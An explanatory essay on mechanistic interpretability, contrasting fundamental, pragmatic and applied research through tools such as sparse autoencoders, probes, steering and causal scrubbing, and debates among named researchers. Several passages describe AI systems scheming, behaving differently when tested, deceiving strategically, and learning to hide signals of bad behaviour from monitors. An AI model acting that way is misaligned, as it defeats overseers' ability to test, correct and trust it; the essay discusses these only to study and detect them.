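# Fundamental and applied research in mechanistic interpretability

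## What counts as fundamental and as applied interpretability research

Mechanistic interpretability seeks to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal activations and weights. The field exists because nobody writes a neural network's algorithm by hand. Developers choose an architecture, training data and an objective, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts up to billions of numbers until the network does well. This doesn't tell developers how the network gets its answers, and its method can be odd. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, rather than adding and carrying as a person might, and researchers understood it only in retrospect.

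Fundamental (or basic) research aims to understand how networks compute, whatever use may follow. Applied research aims to accomplish a given practical task, such as monitoring a deployed model for misuse. The difference became openly debated at the end of 2025, when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, had dropped the goal of complete reverse-engineering in favour of work that it checks against concrete tasks relevant to AI safety. The team calls this work pragmatic and denies that it is applied.

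### Inside a transformer

Most of the research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, that is, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At each token's position a running vector, the *residual stream*, carries the intermediate result from layer to layer. Writing h for the stream as it enters a layer, the stream that leaves the layer is

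h + A(h) + M(h + A(h))

where A is the layer's attention and M its MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each layer only adds to the stream. If one leaves aside some rescaling, the stream at any depth therefore equals the original token vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed, and researchers can ask of each component what its contribution was. At the top, the network converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

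Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the results into proportions that sum to one, and adds a mix of the values in those proportions to the stream. MLP layers work on each position separately. They multiply the vector by a matrix, apply a simple nonlinear function and multiply by a second matrix. Researchers have traced much of the network's factual recall to these layers. The numbers in all these matrices are the *weights*, which stay the same once training ends. The *activations* are the numbers the network computes for a particular input using the weights.

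Neurons in an MLP layer often respond to several seemingly unrelated things, so researchers look for *features* instead. These are properties of the input or of the model's state that the network represents internally, often as a direction in the space of activations. The further an activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call something a feature only if its activation predicts the presence of a concept and changing that activation changes the behaviour associated with the concept. They also warn that a direction which shifts a model towards refusing requests may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

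The usual explanation for neurons with mixed meanings is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store many extra features with some interference, which stays tolerable as long as few features are active at once. Each neuron then helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons can end up with mixed meanings even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

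A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. It is a subgraph of the network's computational graph, in which the nodes are heads, MLP layers or features and the edges show how information flows between them. The standard example is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads work in sequence. The earlier head adds information about the preceding token to each position. The later head uses this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises the logit of the token that followed it. If "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, the circuit makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

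### Tools for reading and changing activations

If features lie in superposition, something has to pull them apart. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + e

The dᵢ are the directions in the dictionary, fᵢ (zero or positive) gives the strength of entry i on this input, b is a constant offset, and e is the error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to capture. Training minimises

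‖e‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

in which the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity, with λ setting the rate of exchange. Without the sparsity term the SAE could use thousands of entries at once, and nobody would be much the wiser. With λ too high, the error grows. Ideally one would penalise the number of active entries, but that number changes in jumps and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, so the standard version penalises their size. (The directions must keep unit length. Otherwise the SAE could shrink every fᵢ, lengthen every dᵢ to match, and lower the penalty with no gain in sparsity.) Researchers call an entry a *latent*, since what it stands for is something they have to work out afterwards. Nobody gives the SAE labels, and this is why it can turn up things that nobody was looking for.

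A *probe* starts from the other end. The researcher picks a concept, collects labelled examples and trains a simple classifier on the activations, typically

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a learned direction, b a learned constant, and σ squashes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Sharkey and colleagues place SAEs and probes on opposite sides of a divide in method. Reverse engineering splits a network into parts and then works out the role of each, while concept-based interpretability begins with a role and searches for the part that fills it. A successful probe shows that the information is there in the activations. Whether the network makes any use of it is another matter.

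Researchers test whether a network uses information by intervening on its activations. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two prompts, such as a question about a famous song and the same question about an obscure one. They then copy a single activation from the first run into the second and measure what fraction of the difference in logits between the two runs this restores. The result is 1 if the patched run predicts what the famous-song run predicted, and 0 if the copied activation made no difference.

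The bluntest tool is *steering*:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the *steering vector*, a direction added to the activations while the model runs, and α sets the strength (a negative α subtracts). The vector can be the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, or it can be one of an SAE's dᵢ, in which case steering amounts to increasing fᵢ by hand. Steering requires no theory of the network, which makes it attractive for practical work but also means that a successful result is weak evidence about how the network normally works.

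### Basic, applied, and both at once

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, defines basic and applied research in its Frascati Manual, the standard for statistics on research spending. The manual defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but is done mainly with a specific practical aim.

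Taken literally, this definition of basic research would exclude much interpretability work that its practitioners regard as basic. Google DeepMind's team notes that even during its years of ambitious reverse-engineering, it hoped the results would eventually help advanced AI go well. The team did have an application in view, though it didn't work on that application from day to day. Immediate aim is a better way to classify projects in this field than ultimate motive, because nearly everyone in the safety part of the field would give the same motive.

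In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes classified research by two separate questions, whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use drive it. He was objecting to the picture of basic and applied research as two ends of a line, which implies that every step towards use is a step away from understanding. Stokes thought the history of science showed otherwise. In his scheme, Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom sought understanding without being driven by use, while Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting was driven by use and did not seek fundamental understanding. Louis Pasteur's work fits both descriptions, since he studied fermentation and disease because they caused people practical trouble, and he helped to found microbiology in the process. The fourth quadrant, for research with neither aim, includes the careful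 study of particulars for its own sake.

The modular-addition study belongs in Bohr's quadrant, and a probe that someone trains to flag misuse, without caring why it works, belongs in Edison's. Pasteur's quadrant contains the most work. Sharkey and colleagues even include practical use in their definition of understanding a network, which is the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals.

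### Ambitious, curiosity-driven, pragmatic, applied

*Ambitious interpretability* is the part of fundamental research that aims at complete or near-complete reverse-engineering. According to Barez and colleagues, its advocates also want measurable progress. An explanation of a feature should be good enough to simulate the feature's behaviour, and interventions should show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for what it is meant to explain. Current methods do badly on strict versions of these tests, so advocates plan to start with looser versions and tighten them.

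*Curiosity-driven* describes how a researcher picks the next step, not how complete the final account should be. Google DeepMind gives the example of a project under Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that began with the question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers, who weren't trying to reverse-engineer the whole network, spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before they found a direction in activation space that seemed to correspond to the model's assistant persona.

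Researchers in *pragmatic interpretability* choose problems by their bearing on AI safety and use whatever method works. They start with a theory of change, an account of how the work could help. From this they derive a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal, and then a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that stands in for that goal and lets them check progress. For example, they may want to be able to evaluate how well aligned future models are. One obstacle is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, so the North Star is to stop models from acting differently when tested. The proxy task is to try to suppress this effect in a current model that shows it.

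Nanda (2025) distinguished this from applied research, which it closely resembles, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement. His team uses "applied interpretability" for work whose objective is a real, present-day task. A proxy task only provides evidence about a goal that nobody can test yet, and it can be as modest as predicting that some intervention will have some effect. Researchers should therefore drop a proxy once it stops tracking the goal. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark and still miss every case of strategic deception, and for a pragmatic project that would mean the benchmark had failed. An applied team can't drop its task for such a reason. If its job is to catch misuse in this month's traffic, it succeeds by catching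 it, whatever the result implies about later models.

The distinction holds, but it is narrower than the flat "no" suggests. Most pragmatic work would count as applied research under the Frascati definitions, because it is directed at a specific practical aim, even if that aim is some years off. Nanda's team objects to tying the work to present-day tasks. This difference is easy to miss. The comparison table in Barez and colleagues' survey, for example, gives the main focus of pragmatic interpretability as "immediate safety interventions", which is closer to what Nanda's team means by applied.

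Google DeepMind also sorts research with a two-by-two grid. It separates white-box methods, which use a model's internals, from black-box methods, which do not, and work aimed at understanding from work with other aims. White-box work aimed at understanding is mechanistic interpretability proper. White-box work with other aims, such as steering a model or monitoring it with a probe, is labelled "model internals", a term the team admits is sloppy. Black-box work aimed at understanding includes reading a model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) or forcing it to continue from an opening like "My secret plan is". Black-box work with other aims is standard machine learning. The team used to do only work that was both white-box and aimed at understanding, but now does work that meets either condition. The grid does not match the division between fundamental and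 applied research. For example, reading a chain of thought to find out why a product misbehaved yesterday is aimed at understanding, but it is also applied work.

Finer divisions exist. Barez and colleagues distinguish six "orientations", by which they mean research programmes with their own goals and assumptions:

- pragmatic interpretability
- ambitious interpretability
- developmental interpretability, which seeks a mathematical account of how representations and capabilities form during training
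- interpretability across time, which wants to predict and alter the course of training before bad behaviour sets in
- introspective interpretability, which trains models to explain themselves
- automated interpretability, which hands the analysis to software pipelines and AI agents

The survey treats these six entries as compatible, and only the pragmatic and ambitious entries are sides in the current dispute. The other four are defined by what they study (training) or the method they use (self-report, automation), and researchers can pursue any of them with pragmatic or ambitious aims. For example, a simple probe used as an early warning during training is pragmatic, while a theory of why a circuit forms during training is ambitious.

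### One finding, three projects

The differences between fundamental and applied research are easier to see in an example than in definitions. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why language models sometimes invent facts and sometimes admit ignorance. They asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

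They then ran SAEs on the activations at the last token of each name. They scored each latent by the fraction of known entities on which it was active minus the fraction of unknown ones, or the reverse. To find latents that worked for entities in general, they ranked the latents by their lowest score across the four types. The best ones were in the middle layers and separated known from unknown entities well. One latent responds to "Michael Jordan" and to the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responds to "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

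The researchers then steered the models with these directions. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the smaller model decline to answer nearly every time, while adding the "known" direction slightly lowered the refusal rate. When the researchers altered the weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, refusals fell sharply. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" direction. The SAEs were trained on the base model, before any fine-tuning for chat, so the fine-tuning apparently repurposed an existing mechanism.

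A *fundamental* project would investigate how the network computes recognition, which components produce the signal, and what depends on it downstream. It would measure how much of the behaviour an explanation accounts for under intervention. Ferrando and colleagues did part of this. With activation patching they located later attention heads that carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt. These heads attend less to unknown entities, and adding the "unknown" direction reduces their attention even to known ones, so the direction interferes with recall itself as well as with the wording of the reply. This doesn't explain how the signal arises. Steering also doesn't establish how far the model relies on the direction in normal operation, because the added vector had about twice the norm of the residual stream, and a vector that large may produce effects that never occur normally.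 The weight-editing result is better evidence of that reliance. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) audits the same two latents to distinguish the effects of steering from the model's own mechanism. A fundamental project is finished when the explanation is complete enough, though a more detailed one is always possible.

A *pragmatic* project is judged by whether its discovery is real and whether it teaches anything that applies elsewhere. Google DeepMind describes the study in retrospect as an exploratory project of this kind. The researchers were using SAEs to study hallucinations when they found the latents by chance. They then found a proxy task, a causal intervention that changes whether the model refuses or hallucinates. The team requires the intervention to be non-trivial, since many vectors can disrupt a model's tendency to say it doesn't know. This one qualified because the search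 that found it did not involve refusal. Once the prediction was confirmed, the project could stop. The team valued it less for what it revealed about hallucination than for the evidence that SAEs can reveal unexpected things.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) is an *applied* project, aimed at reducing the number of invented facts that reach users. It tests ways to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as a model writes them. Three of the researchers, including Nanda, had worked on the earlier study, so the terms "fundamental" and "applied" describe projects, not people. The two projects' methods have little in common. Here, another language model with web search labelled the entities in long answers as supported or not, and the researchers trained linear probes on those labels. They did not use an SAE or explain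 what the probe's direction means. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a fabricated entity gets a higher score than a genuine one (0.5 is chance). On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, the linear probe reached 0.87, and a version that also adjusts the model's weights reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, takes more computation and reached 0.71.

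That is a success as research, but by the authors' own account it is unfinished as an application. With the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, it catches only about 70% of the fabricated ones, and using it to cut hallucinations meaningfully loses about half of the correct answers. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same discovery differently, using the recognition latents themselves as core components of a method for making a model forget chosen material.

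| Kind of work | Aim | Object studied | Typical method | Measure of success | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | Complete or near-complete account of how a network computes | Mostly small networks and single circuits so far | Decomposition, circuit discovery, patching | Explanations hold up under intervention | A full account; until then, stricter tests |
| Curiosity-driven | Insight into a puzzling phenomenon | Any model that shows it | Open exploration with any tool | A finding that survives a test | The researcher's judgement |
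| Pragmatic | Progress towards a safety goal for future models | Current models that resemble future ones in the relevant way | Simplest method that works, black-box or white-box | Result on a proxy task | Check after a fixed period, ideally two weeks; drop the line if no proxy task supports it |
| Applied | Solving a given task now | The model in use and its real inputs | Cheapest adequate method | Accuracy, cost and speed against alternatives | The tool meets the requirement, or a rival does |

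## The case for fundamental research

Some defenders of fundamental research argue for ambitious interpretability, because they think safety will eventually require a complete account of how models work. Others defend research driven by curiosity, whether or not it ever leads to such an account. One can accept either argument and reject the other.

### Why complete understanding?

Chris Olah (2023) explained in *Interpretability Dreams* why he and his colleagues at Anthropic begin with the smallest parts of a network (features, weights and small circuits), although the questions that matter for safety concern whole models. He argued that researchers who look for something they expect in a network will usually seem to find it, even if it isn't there, because so much else in the network correlates with it.

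His example is an image classifier that has a dog-head detector in one of its layers. The layers just before it have separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. If someone trains a linear probe on one of those earlier layers to predict dog heads, the probe will do very well, since a weighted sum of snout, fur and eyes is nearly a dog head. The researcher will then conclude that the layer represents dog heads, when the network hasn't put the parts together yet.

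Olah argues that researchers can settle such questions for a small enough circuit, because a statement about its behaviour becomes a mathematical claim that anyone can check against the weights. These statements are tiny compared with "this model is honest", but he hopes that researchers will be able to break the large statements down into small ones. Mathematicians rarely work from axioms and programmers rarely write machine code, but both can do so when they need to check something. Olah expects most interpretability to happen at higher levels too, where researchers would study recurring patterns of circuits, or perhaps the network's equivalent of organs.

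Complete understanding only becomes necessary for the claims Olah eventually wants to make, for example that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Such a claim covers every possible input, including inputs unlike the training data, while machine learning results are normally averages over some distribution of inputs. With a complete set of features, researchers could check, one by one, a list that in some sense covers everything the model can do. If a tenth of the features were missing, they couldn't claim "never", because the feature that matters might be among the missing ones. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and gives it a significant chance of failing.

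Leo Gao of OpenAI argued for fundamental research two and a half years later, when opinion had shifted. Robert Wiblin had introduced his 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". Gao disagreed with such assessments in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), which he presents as his personal opinion.

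Gao compares understanding a network's mechanism to using a debugger. A programmer without one inserts print statements, which display chosen values while the program runs. Each run yields a little information, and the resulting picture is often confusing or wrong. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect its state directly, which tends to reveal several false assumptions they hadn't noticed making. Testing a model from the outside is like working with print statements. Gao's example is *scheming*, where a model behaves well for now in order to pursue its own aims later. A scheming model and an honest one may give the same answers on every test, in which case more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes much the same point in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, where he says that looking for deception by talking to the model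 is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists.

Gao's other reason is that understanding stays useful as models change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably look very different from current models, so researchers should prefer knowledge that will still apply to it. He contrasts this with someone who fixes broken software by switching settings on and off until it runs, without learning why the fix works or when it will stop working. Someone who understands why a safety method works can at least say which changes would break it, and so gets a warning even if the method doesn't carry over to AGI.

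Put together, Olah's and Gao's argument looks like this:

1. A dangerous model and a harmless one can behave alike in every test that developers are able to run, so somebody has to look inside.
2. A partial look inside easily misleads.
3. Future systems will differ from today's, and people can rely on a safety method in a new system only if they know why it works.
4. Researchers can measure their progress towards complete understanding.
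5. Therefore some of the field should aim at complete understanding.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from understanding to *complete* understanding. A programmer with a debugger can examine the part of the program where the bug might be without first understanding the rest. A commenter on the essay noticed this and remarked that a vision for debugging would look quite different from Gao's. Premise 2 helps somewhat because it gives a reason to distrust quick looks, but a study of one circuit can be careful without being complete. Only Olah's wish to say "never" requires complete understanding, and he is least sure about that part of his plan.

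Premise 3 is also open to doubt because it depends on what Olah calls *universality*, the tendency of different networks to learn the same features and circuits. He says it would make little sense to study cells in general if every species had cells of a completely different design. Likewise, if universality were mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. He expects universality to hold to some extent, and points to features that recur across many vision models. Google DeepMind's team replies that much interpretability work doesn't transfer well, and that researchers who worry about this might prefer topics such as superposition, which have stayed relevant for years and across architectures. That seems right, but it is a problem for the argument. General knowledge about how networks store and combine information is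 more likely to last than a complete map of one model, which is likely to go out of date with that model.

### Gao's two metrics

Premise 4 may be the most surprising, because a field without a definition of "full understanding" doesn't seem to have good feedback. Gao answers that capabilities researchers have no agreed definition of AGI either, yet have made very rapid progress with imperfect benchmarks. He proposes metrics based on feature quality and circuit faithfulness, the two standards that Barez and colleagues' survey attributes to advocates of ambitious work.

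*Feature quality* is about whether people understand what a feature responds to. A researcher writes an explanation of when the feature is active, such as "names of European cities". A person or a language model then reads the explanation and some text, and estimates how active the feature should be at each token, without seeing the real activations. The researcher puts these simulated values into the network in place of the real ones, lets the rest of the network run as usual, and measures how much worse it performs. With a sparse autoencoder, for instance, one could replace the activation vector x with

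x̂ = b + Σ f̂ᵢdᵢ

where f̂ᵢ is the strength that the simulator predicts from the explanation of entry i. If performance holds up, the explanations contain everything that the network needed from x.

This test is demanding. It drops the error term e, so anything the dictionary fails to capture counts against the result. The explanations also have to be right about when features are inactive. If the feature in the example responds only to capital cities, the simulator will wrongly activate it for Barcelona, and later layers will receive a signal they would not receive in normal operation. A vague explanation can seem to fit the texts on which a feature is most active, but it would do badly on this test. The simulator also has to get thousands of features right at the same time.

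For *circuit faithfulness*, Gao prefers to test whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient with *causal scrubbing*, or some successor to it. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research developed the method in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* because they found existing tests too improvised. Researchers usually remove a component and see what breaks, which can show that the component matters but reveals little about what information it carries. Causal scrubbing is based on the idea that any explanation of a network implies that certain activations are interchangeable between inputs. Researchers can therefore swap those activations and check whether the network still behaves as before.

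An exact hypothesis needs three parts: a graph G of the computation the network performs, a smaller graph I of the proposed explanation, with human-readable nodes, and a mapping c that assigns each node of I to a node of G and preserves the connections. If no node of I maps to some part of G, that part is irrelevant to the behaviour under the hypothesis.

Chan and colleagues illustrate it with a toy network that receives three numbers, z₁, z₂ and z₃, and has to predict whether a label is true or false. Three internal nodes, A, B and C, feed into a fourth, D. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether z₁ is greater than 3, B checks whether z₂ is greater than 3, and D checks whether at least one of these holds. C and z₃ are irrelevant. This permits two kinds of exchange:

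- **Equivalent values.** Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). The first number is above 3 in both, so A should carry the same information in both cases. One can therefore run the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4). The same goes for D, since each input has at least one number above 3. It doesn't go for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't.
- **Irrelevant values.** A is supposed to use only z₁, so one can feed it z₂ and z₃ from any other input. As C is supposed not to matter at all, one can run it on a completely different input.

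The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. At each node that the hypothesis includes, it picks a random input that agrees with the original on the value the node is supposed to represent, and it replaces whatever is supposed to be irrelevant with values from arbitrary inputs. It makes as many of these exchanges at once as the hypothesis permits. The researcher then compares the network's average loss (its prediction error) before and after. One can put the result on a scale:

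(L_shuffled − L_scrubbed) / (L_shuffled − L_model)

Here L_model is the original loss, L_scrubbed is the loss after the exchanges, and L_shuffled is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so that they contain no information about the right answer. A score of 1 means the network did as well as before the exchanges, and 0 means it did no better than the shuffled outputs.

The hypothesis that everything in the network matters exactly as it is gets a score of 1, because it permits no exchanges. The score is therefore only meaningful when considered with how specific the hypothesis is. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a broad hypothesis that passes, making it more specific step by step, and watching how the loss changes. They also acknowledge that some wrong hypotheses will pass, partly because the test only sorts inputs into groups that should be interchangeable.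 If A in fact signalled that z₁ is *not* above 3, the groups and the score would be the same. That mistake is harmless, but the researchers don't guarantee that every hypothesis that passes is a good one.

Gao reports that every existing interpretability method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics he and others can think of. He is fairly cheerful about this because it leaves the field plenty of room to make its tests stricter. In recent work on sparse circuits, for example, his team replaced every component outside a circuit with its average over all the pretraining data. Earlier work used the average over prompts for the task being studied, which is less strict because that average still carries information about the task. Full causal scrubbing would be stricter still. He does see a problem with incentives, because nobody wants to write a paper that gets a familiar-looking result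 under a stricter test and so doesn't look like an advance. He proposes that researchers give more credit for rigour.

Counting the zeros as a strength is odd, because a test on which every method scores zero can't tell a better method from a worse one. Researchers have to get their feedback from weaker metrics, and they need some reason to believe that doing better on these brings a nonzero score on the strict ones closer. Capabilities research has a long record of systems improving on easy benchmarks and later on hard ones. Gao can point to stricter ablations and much simpler circuits, which is a start. But his essay doesn't identify the metrics behind the zeros, so it's hard to tell whether the field still has a long way to go or whether no explanation short enough for people to read could ever pass the test.

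### Can anyone understand a whole model?

The commenter who questioned the debugger analogy thinks it is the latter, and argues this by offering Gao three successively weaker goals. The first is that a person can answer any question about a model from their own understanding. The commenter objects that models take on more of the world's detail than any human could hold. The second is that the person answers one question at a time, taking as long as they like to look up the relevant parts. They would still have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer, which again requires knowledge of the whole. The third is that the answer only has to be much better supported than anything a pragmatic method could deliver. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this goal, but two features of real networks make it hard to reach. One is self-repair, where later components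 make up for a component that a researcher has removed. The other is negative heads, which are attention heads that push against the answer the network ends up giving. The commenter also asks why work towards this third goal should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic.

The middle step is the serious objection, and it applies directly to Olah's plan, because a claim that something "never" happens implies that nothing hidden invalidates it. The question about the name matters less, because Gao's project has a different goal from one that stops when a proxy task succeeds, whatever it is called. Gao hopes for an interpretable GPT-1, a version of OpenAI's first GPT language model that people could understand throughout, and then for an interpretable GPT-2 that builds on whatever they learned from the first. The commenter doesn't want the work to stop. They like most of the research that Gao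 lists and think much of it is more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems. They object to pursuing a goal that is probably impossible just because it would be good to reach. Gao accepts that full understanding might not be possible, but defends pursuing it as a risky project that would be very valuable if it succeeded.

Olah had anticipated the worry about detail and hoped that structure within networks would make the detail manageable. Features often come in families, such as detectors for one pattern at many orientations, or neurons in a language model that each respond to a given token in a given language. A person can understand a database with millions of entries because they understand how it is organised, and a network with millions of features might be similar. If that fails, AI systems could do the analysis. Olah accepts that this may be necessary but would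 rather avoid it, partly from taste (he compares it to the computer proof of the four-colour theorem, which no human can follow) and partly because people would need to trust one AI to audit another.

In the discussion of Gao's essay, a mathematician suggested that every small region of the data might have a good mechanistic explanation, but that these might not combine into one explanation of the whole model. Neither hope covers this case, in which researchers could explain any answer the model gives but couldn't say what it would never do.

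Even a complete account of a model might leave practical work to do. Amodei imagines that researchers knew all of a model's concepts and circuits, and then asks, "So what?" He sees a gap between theory and practical value that Anthropic has only begun to close. He writes of an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings, but his goal for the company for 2027 is that interpretability should reliably detect *most* problems in a model, which is much less than Olah's "never".

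Perhaps the better argument for ambitious work doesn't depend on finishing it. Another commenter pointed out that pragmatic methods tend to find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it, which rewards the model for hiding the signal as much as for behaving better. Developers can slow this effect, for example by using the signal to choose between models rather than to train them, but the effect still limits how much they can use the method. Someone who understands where the behaviour comes from might be able to correct its cause. On this view, even a research programme with very limited present results is promising if it could produce useful ones after ten years of work with a lot of help from AI, though that much time may not be available.

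### Bau's telescope

David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab at Northeastern University, makes a different case. The organisers of a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asked him what he thought of pragmatic interpretability. His reply, *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), tells a story about glass.

In 1600 the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice, made very clear glass and ground it into lenses for spectacles. Bau calls this pragmatic glassmaking, and he means no insult: spectacles roughly doubled the working life of people who needed them, and he would be nearly blind without his own. In 1608 the Dutch spectacle-maker Hans Lipperhey applied for a patent on a spyglass, which soon sold well across Europe. Galileo heard of it in 1609, built his own with Murano glass, and raised the magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian senators ships that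 they wouldn't be able to see with the naked eye for hours, and they doubled his salary. Then he turned the telescope on the sky, where there were no ships, and saw craters on the moon and the moons of Jupiter. Bau presents this as direct evidence for Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves around the Sun. (Strictly, the moons of Jupiter only showed that not everything circles the Earth, but that was bad enough for the old picture.)

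The story is meant to show that the same lenses can serve an urgent practical need and, when someone curious uses them, change how people see their place in the universe. Bau thinks interpretability has reached a similar moment. For thousands of years humans were the only clear example of rational thought. Now there is a second example, and scientists can take it apart and inspect every calculation in it. They can therefore use experiments to study old questions about the nature of thinking, belief and meaning. Answers to these questions are worth having even if they have no practical use, so some researchers should pursue them for their own sake.

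This would be a weak argument about safety, but Bau doesn't offer it as one. He sorts his lab's research into three kinds: adversarial, which includes lie detection and is closest to the pragmatic programme; scientific; and what he calls empowerment, which uses AI to extend what humans understand, for example by teaching people things that only a model has learned. He considers empowerment the most important, and defends science because he thinks it needs defending. People who care most about advanced AI going well can agree with everything he says about the value of knowledge and still work on something else. The analogy also assumes that a language model is a second example of thinking, which is one of the questions the research would have to answer.

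Galileo may not be the best example of curiosity without an aim. A reader of Bau's post objected that Galileo had long worked on the great questions of his day and pointed his telescope at the sky in the hope of settling them. Bau agreed, rewrote a paragraph, and added that he hadn't meant to recommend idle musing. Galileo's astronomy also owed much to practical interests, since spectacle-makers invented the telescope and senators interested in shipping rewarded its improvement.

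### Ngo and Shah on theories of change

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, drew a stronger conclusion from a similar starting point. He was responding to Google DeepMind's announcement, and in particular to its advice that researchers should start from a theory of change. In his view this way of reasoning itself steers people away from important discoveries. He asked his readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world, then trying to do it *before* they had come up with the theory, and finally considering only plans that would work within ten years. Spelled out, the argument is:

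1. Nobody can say beforehand what the most important discoveries will be good for, because one would need the discovery in order to say it.
2. Researchers who insist on a theory of change choose projects whose use they can explain beforehand.
3. So they tend to pass over the work that leads to the most important discoveries.
4. Making advanced AI safe depends on discoveries of this kind.
5. Therefore more researchers should follow open questions without a theory of change.

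A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* describes a similar filter at the end of a project. Interpretability work has overhead that black-box methods don't, yet people judge both by the same numbers. The work that survives is whatever beat the black-box baseline, and it may not be what taught people the most.

Premise 2 is a little unfair to the pragmatic programme, which does make room for exploratory projects, although its two-week check, even with an extension, would not have suited Darwin. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed Premise 4. Ngo had described much of AI safety as having a "marginalist" mindset, and Shah wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people believe such approaches can reduce the risk substantially. Shah argued that the vast majority of progress in the world happens through small steps, so anyone who thinks they can succeed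 that way should generally prefer to do so.

This led Ngo to withdraw the word. He had used it for two kinds of work that he distrusted. One was work no longer meant to make models safer, which mainly aimed to persuade politicians or company leaders. The other was still meant to make models safer, but through engineering. He wanted more science, which he recognised by two signs: it could reveal something fundamental about intelligence, and if it succeeded, people would know *in advance* that a system was safe. He worried that pragmatic interpretability was nominally engineering and might drift into persuasion. Work on evaluation awareness, for example, could help to fix models, but it could also end up as a way of producing better evidence for politicians. Shah kept the same position under the new terms, and noted that "engineering" in Ngo's sense includes much of what most people would call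 science.

Ngo and Shah disagreed less than it first seemed. Ngo argued that work needs to aim at something principled to be *robustly* good, but he denied believing that everyone will die unless somebody understands intelligence from first principles. He named mechanistic interpretability as one of only two areas of AI safety that met his standard, and he couldn't tell whether most of the rest helped or harmed. Shah conceded that any part of the field has at least a 10% chance of making things worse, but still expected the whole to reduce risk substantially. So their disagreement is about how much to rely on engineering work whose success nobody can guarantee beforehand. The examples of Newton and Darwin don't help much to settle this, because they show that curiosity sometimes leads to enormous advances, but not how often, or whether the current problem requires a breakthrough like theirs.

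Google DeepMind's team also replies that work can be intellectually satisfying without being true, let alone important, and that the field probably has too much satisfying work already, since it attracts people anyway. The team grants that basic science may produce more of the rare, very large successes, and its members disagree about how much priority it deserves. Olah would answer that researchers in a young field without settled methods do better when they follow their own taste, including their sense of beauty, than when they reason backwards from safety goals, because they still lack an overview of the subject. This answer treats taste as a guide to where the discoveries are, which is a more modest claim than that beautiful work is important, but it would need evidence from the field's own record.

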